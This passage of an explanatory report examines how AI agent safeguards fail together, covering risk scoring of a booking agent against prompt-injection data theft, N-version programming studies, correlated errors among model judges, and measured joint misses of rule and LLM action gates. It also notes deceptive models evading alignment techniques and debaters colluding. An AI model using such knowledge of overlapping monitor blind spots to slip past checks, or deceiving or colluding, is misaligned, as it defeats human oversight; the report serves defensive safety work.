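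The gap is small because the notebook dominates. It is also small when every channel is nearly certain to work, so the sandbox's unchanged score of 9 is fair, because closing one of several wide-open channels achieves little. The gap matters most when several routes are moderately likely or unlikely. Suppose "low" means a probability of 0.1. After all three controls, the rule would still rate exfiltration as low, but the four channels in the tree would together give the attacker a 34% chance of getting the records out if they were independent, and as much as 40% if no two ever worked on the same occasion.

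One planted instruction can tell the agent to try a shell command, then an email, then an image. The rule, however, assumes that the attacker is limited to the best single channel. MATRA acknowledges that its rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. It recommends that analysts also look at the full attack surface (all feasible vectors) before choosing controls. For the booking company, that would at least show that four low-rated channels are worse than one.

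### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings in MATRA are expert judgements, so the scores would be subjective even with a perfect rule for combining them. The researchers try to limit this subjectivity by using only three levels, which leaves less room for disagreement, and by recording a rating at every node so that others can check it. But with only three levels, each step has a large effect. When the impact is high, raising the overall likelihood by one level adds 3 points to the risk.

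The risk score for the mistaken database update depends on two scoring choices. The researchers rate the wrong command as moderately likely to be written and, once written, highly likely to succeed. Their lookup table combines these ratings into a high likelihood, which would make the risk 9, but they cap an accident's likelihood at the chance that the mistake happens in the first place, which gives 6. Their impact table also rates accidental damage to the database as moderate, while the final calculation uses high. With a moderate impact, the risk would be 4 before the read-only role and 2 after it. The role lowers the risk in every version, but the accident's priority relative to other risks changes.

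Security professionals have used CVSS, the ten-point scale behind EchoLeak's severity scores, for longer. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of software flaw. The users disagreed about whether an attacker could work over the network, whether the victim had to do something, and whether the damage spread beyond the flawed component. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database disagreed on this last point when scoring EchoLeak. Nine months after the first survey, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings.

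Inconsistency had more to do with the scale's definitions than with the raters' experience or knowledge of the documents. Hiring analysts with more experience may therefore help less than defining "moderate". Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

Analysts can also improve how they collect judgements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts give separate estimates with written reasons before discussing where they differ. They may then revise their numbers but do not have to agree. Written reasons make weak estimates easier to spot. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help attackers. One expert gave the same estimate for every benchmark task related to a given factor, while the others generally expected a model that could solve harder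 tasks to help more. For the booking company, two people could rate every vector separately and discuss only the ones they rated differently.

Discussion cannot replace missing data, however. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or past incidents to start from. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues ran 88 attack cases on a live OpenClaw agent, in scenarios that included stolen credentials, leaked emails and unauthorised refunds. Such tests are better evidence that an attack route works than an expert's rating of "high". The booking company would still have to repeat them on its own set-up, because its allow-list and sandbox could change the results.

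The final multiplication is also a problem because the levels are only ranks. A fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone. If "high" stood for a probability of 80% and "low" for 1%, the likelihood would have fallen 80-fold, but if "low" stood for 20%, it would have fallen only fourfold. Scores from different studies are not comparable either. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which applies attack trees to a healthcare system, multiplies two five-point scales and gives the misdiagnosis of a critical illness a score of 4 × 5 = 20. MATRA's maximum score of 9 would be well below the middle of that scale.

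### What the agent can finish on its own

OpenAI's guide to agent security from August 2026 takes an approach that needs no likelihoods. It describes a deployment in three ways:

- the reachable surface covers what the agent can read, what it can do and where it can send data;
- the effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the controls have done their work;
- the maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

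By default, the booking company's agent could send out every customer's records or cancel every booking without anyone else making a decision. The sandbox removes one destination from the reachable surface, but both outcomes remain possible. Here the maximum completed effect and MATRA's score lead to the same conclusion.

A control that usually works can lower the risk score without lowering the maximum completed effect. A filter that catches most planted instructions could lower the manipulation rating to low and the risk score to 3, just as the read-only role does for the mistaken update. But an email that gets past the filter can still lead to the theft of the entire database. With the read-only role, the agent cannot cancel any bookings, whatever the model writes. MATRA's three levels don't include one for an impossible step, so both controls result in a rating of low. The simplest version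 of Schneier's trees, in which each leaf is either possible or impossible, would distinguish the two controls.

OpenAI gives a similar example, in which an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. Approval restricts sending, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they may leave through another permitted path. At the booking company, if only email needed approval, data could still leave through the Telegram image. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send. The developer could let the agent read only one customer's bookings at a time, so that a successful theft would expose only that customer.

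The maximum completed effect doesn't measure how often the worst outcome would happen. Almost any agent with write access to a live database can do severe damage, so the measure hardly distinguishes between such agents. It also assumes that an approval step stops the agent, even if the person approves nearly everything. If the booking company's developer were no more careful than Anthropic's testers, an approval step would reduce the maximum completed effect to an unsent draft, but most of the harmful emails would still be sent.

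## Separately built programs and models that fail on the same inputs

The booking company's risk of theft could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 because nobody knew whether its outbound channels tended to be open together. Engineers who build backup software systems face a similar uncertainty. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. The Airbus A310's flap control used a simpler system that ran two programs side by side and disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

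### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They suspected that people working apart still make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

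Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already run on several million cases. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

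The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average was 702. The individual failure rates determine how often two or more versions should fail together by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

With the students' failure rates, this comes to about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight versions failed.

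In some pairs of programs, one failed on almost every input that the other failed on. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared 0.3 failures on average.

Some of this came from shared misunderstandings of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

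However, programs with the same mistake sometimes failed on different inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more failed on the same input only eight times.

### The dispute over the experiment

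Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length, but it is Knight and Leveson's own account of the dispute. The critics complained that students had written short programs alone as a class project, with too little testing. They argued that a rigorous version of the method would have removed most of the faults before the main test. In their own study of six programs in six languages, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

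Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults is a poor measure of how often programs fail together. In their own programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same inputs. They found no test of independence in the UCLA group's papers. They also pointed out that the group's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ.

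An experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, provided better evidence than either side's arguments. Its development method closely resembled the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. That group also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. But the programs were still small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the problem they had tested.

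Voting made the programs in the experiment about 17 times more reliable. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three versions, compared with 0.0007 for single versions. But if the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed about once in a million inputs instead of 40 times. A designer who multiplied the individual rates would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

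Independence is even harder to establish for systems that must almost never fail. US aviation rules, as Knight and Leveson describe them, allow a critical system in an airliner about one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a single machine would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at failure rates this low.

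### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that separately written programs fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others, and an input that is hard for one programmer tends to be hard for the rest. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) restates their model for software that AI systems write, review and test.

The same model applies to two checks on an agent. Write m₁(x) for the probability that the first check misses a harmful case x, and m₂(x) for the second. Suppose the checks are independent on any given case, so that both miss it with probability m₁(x)m₂(x). The joint miss rate is the average of this product over all cases:

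joint miss rate = E[m₁m₂] = E[m₁]E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

E is the average over cases, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two checks tend to do badly on the same cases. If a common difficulty raises both miss rates, the covariance cannot be negative.

For example, suppose that two checks miss few of the easy cases and most of the hard ones.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Each check misses | Both miss |
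|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 0.82 × 0.82 = 67.24% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each check misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of cases overall, and both miss the same case 0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.6724 = 6.8% of the time. Someone who knew only the 10% figure would multiply it by itself and expect both to miss 1% of cases.

Even if the two checks share no code and exchange no information, a case the first one misses is probably hard, so the second is likely to miss it too. The second check misses about 68% of the cases that the first misses.

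Adding a third check of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only to 5.5%, whereas it would be 0.1% if the checks failed independently. The choice of test cases matters just as much. If the developers tested only on easy cases, they would find a joint miss rate of 0.04% for two checks, the product of their individual 2% miss rates, so the checks would look independent.

### Different methods can do better than independence

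Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods, each with its own hard cases. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance can be negative. Versions built by the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each check still misses 82% of its hard cases and 2% of the rest, but a different tenth of the cases is hard for each. Both checks still miss 10% overall. The joint miss rate is now

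0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.02 = 0.36%

which is about a third of what independence predicts and a nineteenth of the 6.8% for checks with the same hard cases.

An agent's designer might therefore combine a model that reads an email for signs of manipulation with a rule that checks the recipient against an approved list. Clever wording can defeat the model but does not affect the rule. Ghanem makes the same case for conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs, which do not share a language model's tendencies. However, each of these checks detects only the kinds of fault it was built to detect. The recipient rule, for instance, would not stop a harmful message to someone on the list.

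Ghanem also proposes a way to measure whether a model that reviews code shares the blind spots of the model that wrote it. The tester divides the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own faults by its miss rate on faults that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher one suggests shared blind spots. The planted faults need to be about as hard to find as the writer's own. If they are easier to find, the ratio will exceed 1 even when the reviewer doesn't share the writer's blind spots.

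### Phi, a measure of shared failure

The usual measure of how far two parts fail together is phi (φ), the correlation between their records of failure, with 1 for each failure and 0 for each success. For parts with failure rates p₁ and p₂, this identity defines it:

joint = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When φ is 0, the joint rate is the product of the two rates. A positive φ raises it and a negative φ lowers it. For two checks that each miss 10% of cases:

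| Hard cases | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tenth is hard for both | 6.8% | 6.8 times | 0.64 |
| All cases are equally hard | 1% | Equal | 0 |
| A different tenth is hard for each | 0.36% | 0.36 times | −0.07 |

A low φ can be misleading when the parts have different failure rates, because φ reaches 1 only if two parts fail on exactly the same inputs. The Virginia program that failed on 323 inputs has a φ of only 0.59 with the Irvine program, which failed on all of those inputs and 613 others.

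The other situation is when failures are rare. If two parts each fail once in a thousand cases and φ is 0.1, they fail together at a rate of about 0.0001. That is about a hundred times the rate expected if the failures were independent, although most fields would consider a correlation of 0.1 weak. Anyone reporting φ for a pair of safeguards should therefore also give the joint miss rate.

Readers also need to check which coefficient a paper reports. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) defines the correlation between two classifiers' errors in a way that amounts to φ. However, the figures it gives for classifiers are values of φ_K, a different coefficient that also captures non-linear relationships, so they cannot be used in the identity above.

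### The beta factor

In the difficulty model, no single event causes the checks to fail together. Reliability engineers more often deal with a specific event, such as a power cut that stops two pumps at once. A simple way to include such events is the beta factor (β), the share of a part's failures that come from a common cause and so affect all the parts together.

If a part fails with probability p, a common cause accounts for βp of that, and the part's own separate failures for (1 − β)p. Two such parts both fail with a probability of about

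βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the joint failure rate is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if the failures were independent. The joint rate is therefore about 11 times as high when one failure in ten has a common cause.

Adding a third identical part hardly lowers the joint rate, because βp stays at 0.001 however many parts there are. Halving β would nearly halve the joint rate. A designer who already has two checks can therefore gain more by removing a shared cause than by adding a third check.

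The method is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables every part, whereas a real one might disable two out of three. β also has to come from records of joint failures, which few operators of agents have. The 0.1 here is only an illustration.

### What the parts of an agent can share

Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system. Engineers look for such causes by checking whether the parts share a design, surroundings, instructions, supplies, staff or maintenance. Each of these has a counterpart in an agent.

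| Shared cause | Counterpart in an agent | How it could defeat two checks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Same base model | The agent and the model that reviews its actions overlook the same kind of attack |
| Surroundings | Same context | The reviewing model reads the same web page as the agent, including the planted instruction |
| Instructions | Same prompt | Both models work from a policy that forgets to mention links |
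| Supplies | Same credentials | A stolen administrator password lets an attacker switch off the gate for actions and the email filter |
| Staff | Same operator | A tired employee approves a bad plan and then the payment that follows from it |
| Maintenance | Same update | A new model version weakens both checks on the same day |

Some of these causes are much easier to remove than others. A company can give two checks separate passwords in an afternoon and update the checks a week apart. It can also show the reviewing model only the proposed action, but the reviewer then has less information to judge whether the action makes sense.

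Ghanem's list of what two AI systems can share gives more detail about the models. It separates the training data, the model's ancestry, and the training procedure and vendor, because two models that differ in one may still share the others. For example, models from two companies may have learned from much the same public code. The list also includes the standard that a check uses to judge the work. If that standard is wrong, even checks that apply it perfectly will pass a harmful action. Two programs that flawlessly enforced the calendar assistant's rules would both have let it move the user's most important meeting.

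### Language models that write the same program

Language models have made N-version programming cheap, since a developer can have a model write 50 versions of a program instead of paying 50 programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original anti-missile specification, testing 48 programs on a million random inputs. According to Ghanem, five coding agents running 23 models wrote the programs in three programming languages.

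The programs often failed on the same inputs, and Ron and colleagues trace many of these shared failures to particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had said that none of the shared faults they examined came from ambiguity in the specification, so the agents may have had a problem with the specification that the students did not.

The agents' single versions failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three on 131. The students' single versions failed on 702 inputs on average, and groups of three on about 40. Voting therefore reduced failures about 17-fold for the students and threefold for the agents. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and a few bad versions can dominate such averages. Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.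 A threefold reduction is worth having when extra versions cost little, but it doesn't justify multiplying the versions' failure rates.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had required an acceptance test.

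For each pair of solutions, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one solution fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, the number expected by chance is 4 × 5 ÷ 10 = 2. On average, 65.9% of the pairs for a problem failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. For edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the figure was 71.8%.

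The solutions' average score for overlap rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Most of this increase comes from the number of tests, because the score equals φ × √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Converted to φ, the increase is only from about 0.7 to a little under 0.8. Both values are high, even though the solutions had passed the basic tests.

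Nogueira and colleagues also compared the gain in reliability from voting with the gain that independent failures would allow. Groups of five solutions achieved 44% of that possible gain, while groups of five from a single model achieved 24%. Manual inspection showed that even solutions with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault.

Solutions written from different prompts shared nearly as many failures as those written from the same prompt, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. Changing the programming language reduced shared failures a little. Giving two copies of one model different instructions is unlikely to make their failures much more independent.

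### Whether a different vendor helps

The difference between 24% and 44% shows that mixing models helps, at least for code. The choice of models also matters, even when they come from different vendors. The overlap score averaged 0.80 for the open model GPT-OSS paired with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku paired with DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

However, adding a weak model can make a group less reliable even if it makes the group more diverse. In the same study, groups of five from one model solved 94% of problems and mixed groups solved 91%, even though the mixed groups gained more from voting. This is probably because the strongest models produced more of the solutions that passed the basic tests, so more of the single-model groups came from them.

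Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, which makes 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and reasoning. Each model answered every question five times. They counted how often two models gave the *same* wrong answer and corrected the count for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

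The expected agreement accounts for how often each model errs and how often the other models choose a question's wrong answers. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected. Unlike φ, κ does not count two different wrong answers as a match.

Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which pairs of models would fail together without testing them on the task. They took the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller a file-compression program could make two models' answers when it compressed them together instead of separately. Texts that share patterns compress well together. They adjusted the result for how often each character appeared, so that it reflected the order of the characters.

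κ averaged 0.167 in the fifth of model pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 in the fifth with the least similar text. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks but was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for the models' ability and the similarity of their answers' meaning. Even the pairs with the least similar text agreed on wrong answers more than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou also cite earlier findings that models from different leading companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they fail independently. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools, so their results do not show how often whole agents fail together.

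Shared errors matter particularly when one model judges another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without access to the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

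The bias extended across model families. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Choosing a judge from another vendor therefore removes the most obvious form of the bias but may leave some bias in place.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, it will be harder to find an independent reviewer for the strongest models, whose errors are also the hardest for people to spot. But in code, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models than weaker ones did. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and both include models long since replaced, so it isn't safe to assume that either trend holds for current systems. A team can test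 its own pair of models by running both on the same harmful cases and counting the ones that both miss.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Alignment techniques aim to make a model behave as its developers intend. Developers often combine several so that one may work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that the protection this gives depends on whether the techniques fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

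Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include:

- a model that pretends to be aligned during training;
- very high capability, or sudden jumps in it;
- tasks on which judging an answer is no easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations.

Three of the techniques are closely related. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A variant uses ratings from another model, which follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable supervisor. Dung and Mai conclude that the three share almost all their weaknesses because all depend on feedback and on the same general way of training. Each of the four conditions in the list could make any of the three fail, although capability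 does so in different ways. People cannot reliably rate the answers of a model far more capable than they are, and a sudden jump in capability could leave a supervising model too weak to judge the new one.

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. It does not depend on a judge, but a model that became deceptive early in training might evade it. Dung and Mai judge that the only weakness these two techniques clearly share is that good behaviour in training may not carry over, so they recommend research on combining the two.

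The argument is incomplete because two techniques that share a weakness do not necessarily fail on the same occasions. In the difficulty model, a condition such as deception would make a case hard for both, but the joint failure rate would still depend on how often each fails when the condition holds, and nobody has measured that. Several techniques also act on the same model, so one may strengthen or undo another's effect, which describing them as separate layers omits.

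Dung and Mai's assessments are judgements, which they call exploratory, and they are not always consistent. In iterated amplification, for example, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for models to solve. Dung and Mai describe deception and collusion as possible weaknesses of this technique in the text, but list neither as a weakness in the summary table.

Even so, the argument gives a good reason not to count each technique as a separate safeguard. A developer who adds feedback from a model to feedback from people may gain little protection against a deceptive model. Dung and Mai leave monitoring and other controls around the model out of their comparison, but suggest that these could add protection because they work so differently from the techniques compared. For example, a rule that limits who can receive an agent's email works the same way whether or not the model is deceptive.

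## Rules and model judges that screen an agent's actions: a measurement of joint misses

A rule searches for dangerous text, while a language model interprets the text, so the two might miss different things. Many gates for actions combine them on the assumption that their joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends such layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". In October 2026, Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire tried to measure that worth in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang ran one set of rules and four language models over the same 1,119 actions and counted how often they missed the same dangerous ones.

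### The rules, the judges and the test cases

The 174 rules come from AgentTrust, an open-source action gate that Yang also wrote. Each rule matches particular text, such as a command that deletes every file on a machine. The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They received the type of action, the tool and the exact command, but not the written description of the case, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

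Rules and judges used the same four verdicts: allow, warn (run the action but flag it), block, and review (hold it for a person). Yang reports every result twice, once counting a review verdict on a dangerous action as a catch and once as a miss. In the figures below, it counts as a catch unless noted otherwise.

| Collection | Actions | Should be blocked | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | Yang's own benchmark, which also served to tune the rules |
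| Independent | 630 | 344 | Yang's project wrote it after freezing a version of the rules |
| External | 189 | 87 | A language model wrote it, and an outside annotator confirmed the labels |

The second collection is less independent than its name suggests, because when a case exposed a gap in the rules, Yang added a rule and kept the case. Yang (2026) discloses this in *AgentTrust*, the first report on the system. The rules' miss rate of 6.1% on this collection was therefore measured after those rules were added. For the external collection, the annotator relabelled 224 cases without seeing the original labels and disagreed with the original label on 31. Yang discarded those 31, so the collection leaves out some of the borderline cases that a real gate would have to screen.

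Nobody rewrote an action to get it past the checks. The results describe ordinary dangerous actions and say little about an adaptive attacker.

### Seven joint misses and 29

The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%), while Haiku and Opus each missed 59 (10.5%).

| Pair | Product of the miss rates | Expected joint misses | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 0.134 × 0.105 ≈ 1.4% | 8 | 7 |
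| Haiku and Opus | 0.105 × 0.105 ≈ 1.1% | 6 | 29 |

Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, the rules also missed 7, or 12%, which is close to their usual rate. Haiku missed 29 of the 59, or 49%, which is nearly five times its usual rate. A company that multiplied Opus's and Haiku's miss rates would expect about one dangerous action in 90 to get past both, but about one in 19 did.

Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairs made up of the rules and a judge. The median φ, the correlation between two records of failure, was 0.34 for the pairs of judges and 0.002 for the pairs that included the rules.

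### How many layers a stack is worth

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would let through the same share of dangerous actions. The answer is the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If the two layers fail independently, the joint miss rate is p₁p₂ = g², so n is 2.

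For the rules and Opus, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, and

n = ln(7/560) ÷ ln(0.119) ≈ −4.38 ÷ −2.13 ≈ 2.06

For Haiku and Opus, g is simply 0.105, and

n = ln(29/560) ÷ ln(0.105) ≈ −2.96 ÷ −2.25 ≈ 1.32

By this measure, adding Haiku to Opus is worth about a third of an independent layer. Pairs of judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. A value slightly above 2 means that the pair failed together a little less often than independence predicts. All four judges together were worth 1.79 layers.

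Using a judge from another vendor helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on the independent and external collections. Paired with the other judges, it gave 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic models. It gave 1.84 when paired with the rules. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did find that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but it also found this between accurate models, which are the ones a company would want as judges.

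The scale has an awkward lower end. One might expect two layers that overlap completely to count as one, but they do so only if their miss rates are equal. The joint miss rate can never exceed the lower of the two rates, so the smallest possible value of n is

floor = ln(lower miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

The floor, which is the score under total overlap, is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so both results are easy to interpret. Yang also tested a cruder set of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. When this set is paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, the floor rises to 1.87. The measured values of 1.91 to 1.97 are close to the score for full independence, but they are weak evidence of it because total overlap would have scored almost as high.

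The measure also leaves out how good the layers are. Rearranging the definition gives

joint miss rate = gⁿ

so a stack's protection depends on both g and n. Two independent layers that each miss half of all dangerous actions have an n of 2 and let 25% through. Two layers that each miss 1%, always on the same actions, have an n of 1 and let only 1% through.

### Unfamiliar cloud commands

AgentTrust's rules do much worse on the external collection, which covers cloud accounts, databases and software packages that the default rules don't target. They missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. If such rules were added to a judge, about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses would still get through, even if the two layers' misses were independent.

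A second *AgentTrust* report (Yang, 2026) explains the weakness with pairs of actions that look alike. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may type the same command to read a stored password, so a rule that blocks one also blocks the other. Yang concludes that such cases need a model that can judge intent. But the judges in the October study saw only the command, so they couldn't tell identical commands apart either. Their advantage over rules has to come from clues in the command's text that no rule covered, such as a suspicious destination.

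The external collection also affects the main result. It supplied 46 of the rules' 75 misses, but working back from Yang's figures, Opus missed only one action there. In the independent collection, Opus missed 6 of the 21 dangerous actions that the rules missed, about twice as many as expected if their misses were independent. Calculating the expected joint misses for each collection separately and adding them gives about 4 for the rules and Opus, instead of the 8 from the pooled rates, so the 7 observed are somewhat more than expected.

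Yang's own analysis by collection supports this. All four pairs of rules and a judge fail together more often than chance would predict, though the numbers are small and none of the associations is significant. The judges' failures remain strongly associated with one another. Part of the apparent independence of rules and judges therefore comes from their being weak in different areas. This helps an agent that does many kinds of work, but it would help less if the agent's work resembled only the independent collection.

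Which stack does better also depends on the setting. When review verdicts count as misses, the rules plus a judge beat a pair of judges in all 12 comparisons on the independent collection, but in only 1 of 12 on the external one.

### What a new layer catches

Companies usually test a layer on its own, so Yang examined whether a layer's miss rate in such a test predicts how much it adds to a stack. Yang left out each of the four judges in turn, which gave four stacks of three judges. For each stack, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the stack missed and a new layer caught, then added up the four counts, so one action can be counted up to four times. These results count "review" verdicts as misses.

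| New layer | Its own miss rate | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The same rules with a pack of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| The crude set of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the average judge are about equally accurate, but the rules added nearly four times as many catches. Nineteen dangerous actions got past all four judges, and the rules caught 17 of them. If review counts as a catch, the rules' lead shrinks to 31 against 21.

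More surprisingly, the cloud pack cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but did not improve any stack. On the external collection, it caught 15 more dangerous actions, but all four judges had already caught each of them. A team that tested only the rules would have recorded a clear improvement. This is only one pack, and nearly all of its new catches come from one collection, so other rule packs may well do better.

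The pack also lowered the rules' independence score. On the external collection, the rules and Haiku fell from 2.03 equivalent layers to 1.81, although both versions of the rules shared two misses with Haiku. With the pack, the rules caught more of the actions that Haiku also caught, so the shared misses made up a larger fraction of the rules' remaining misses. A team that chose its layers by n alone would have rejected the pack, even though it reduced the rules' misses without increasing the number of joint misses.

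Extra layers also create more chances for false alarms, because a harmless action has to pass every one. In the first version of AgentTrust, a judge reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked, and the stricter verdict applied. This caught more dangerous actions but raised the share of false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0% and lowered overall accuracy.

### Counting a request for help as a catch

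GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judges did so on 2 to 17, and the rules on 3. GPT-5.5's results change a lot depending on whether a "review" verdict counts as a catch.

| Result | Review is a catch | Review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Dangerous actions it catches that the other three judges miss | 21 | 13 |
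| Equivalent layers when paired with each other judge | 1.40, 1.40 and 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34 and 1.44 |
| Comparisons on the independent collection in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes these as five reversed conclusions, always in favour of the judge that defers most. "Reversed" is too strong for some of them. For example, GPT-5.5 has the lowest miss rate under both counts, but its lead over Opus shrinks from about nine percentage points to one.

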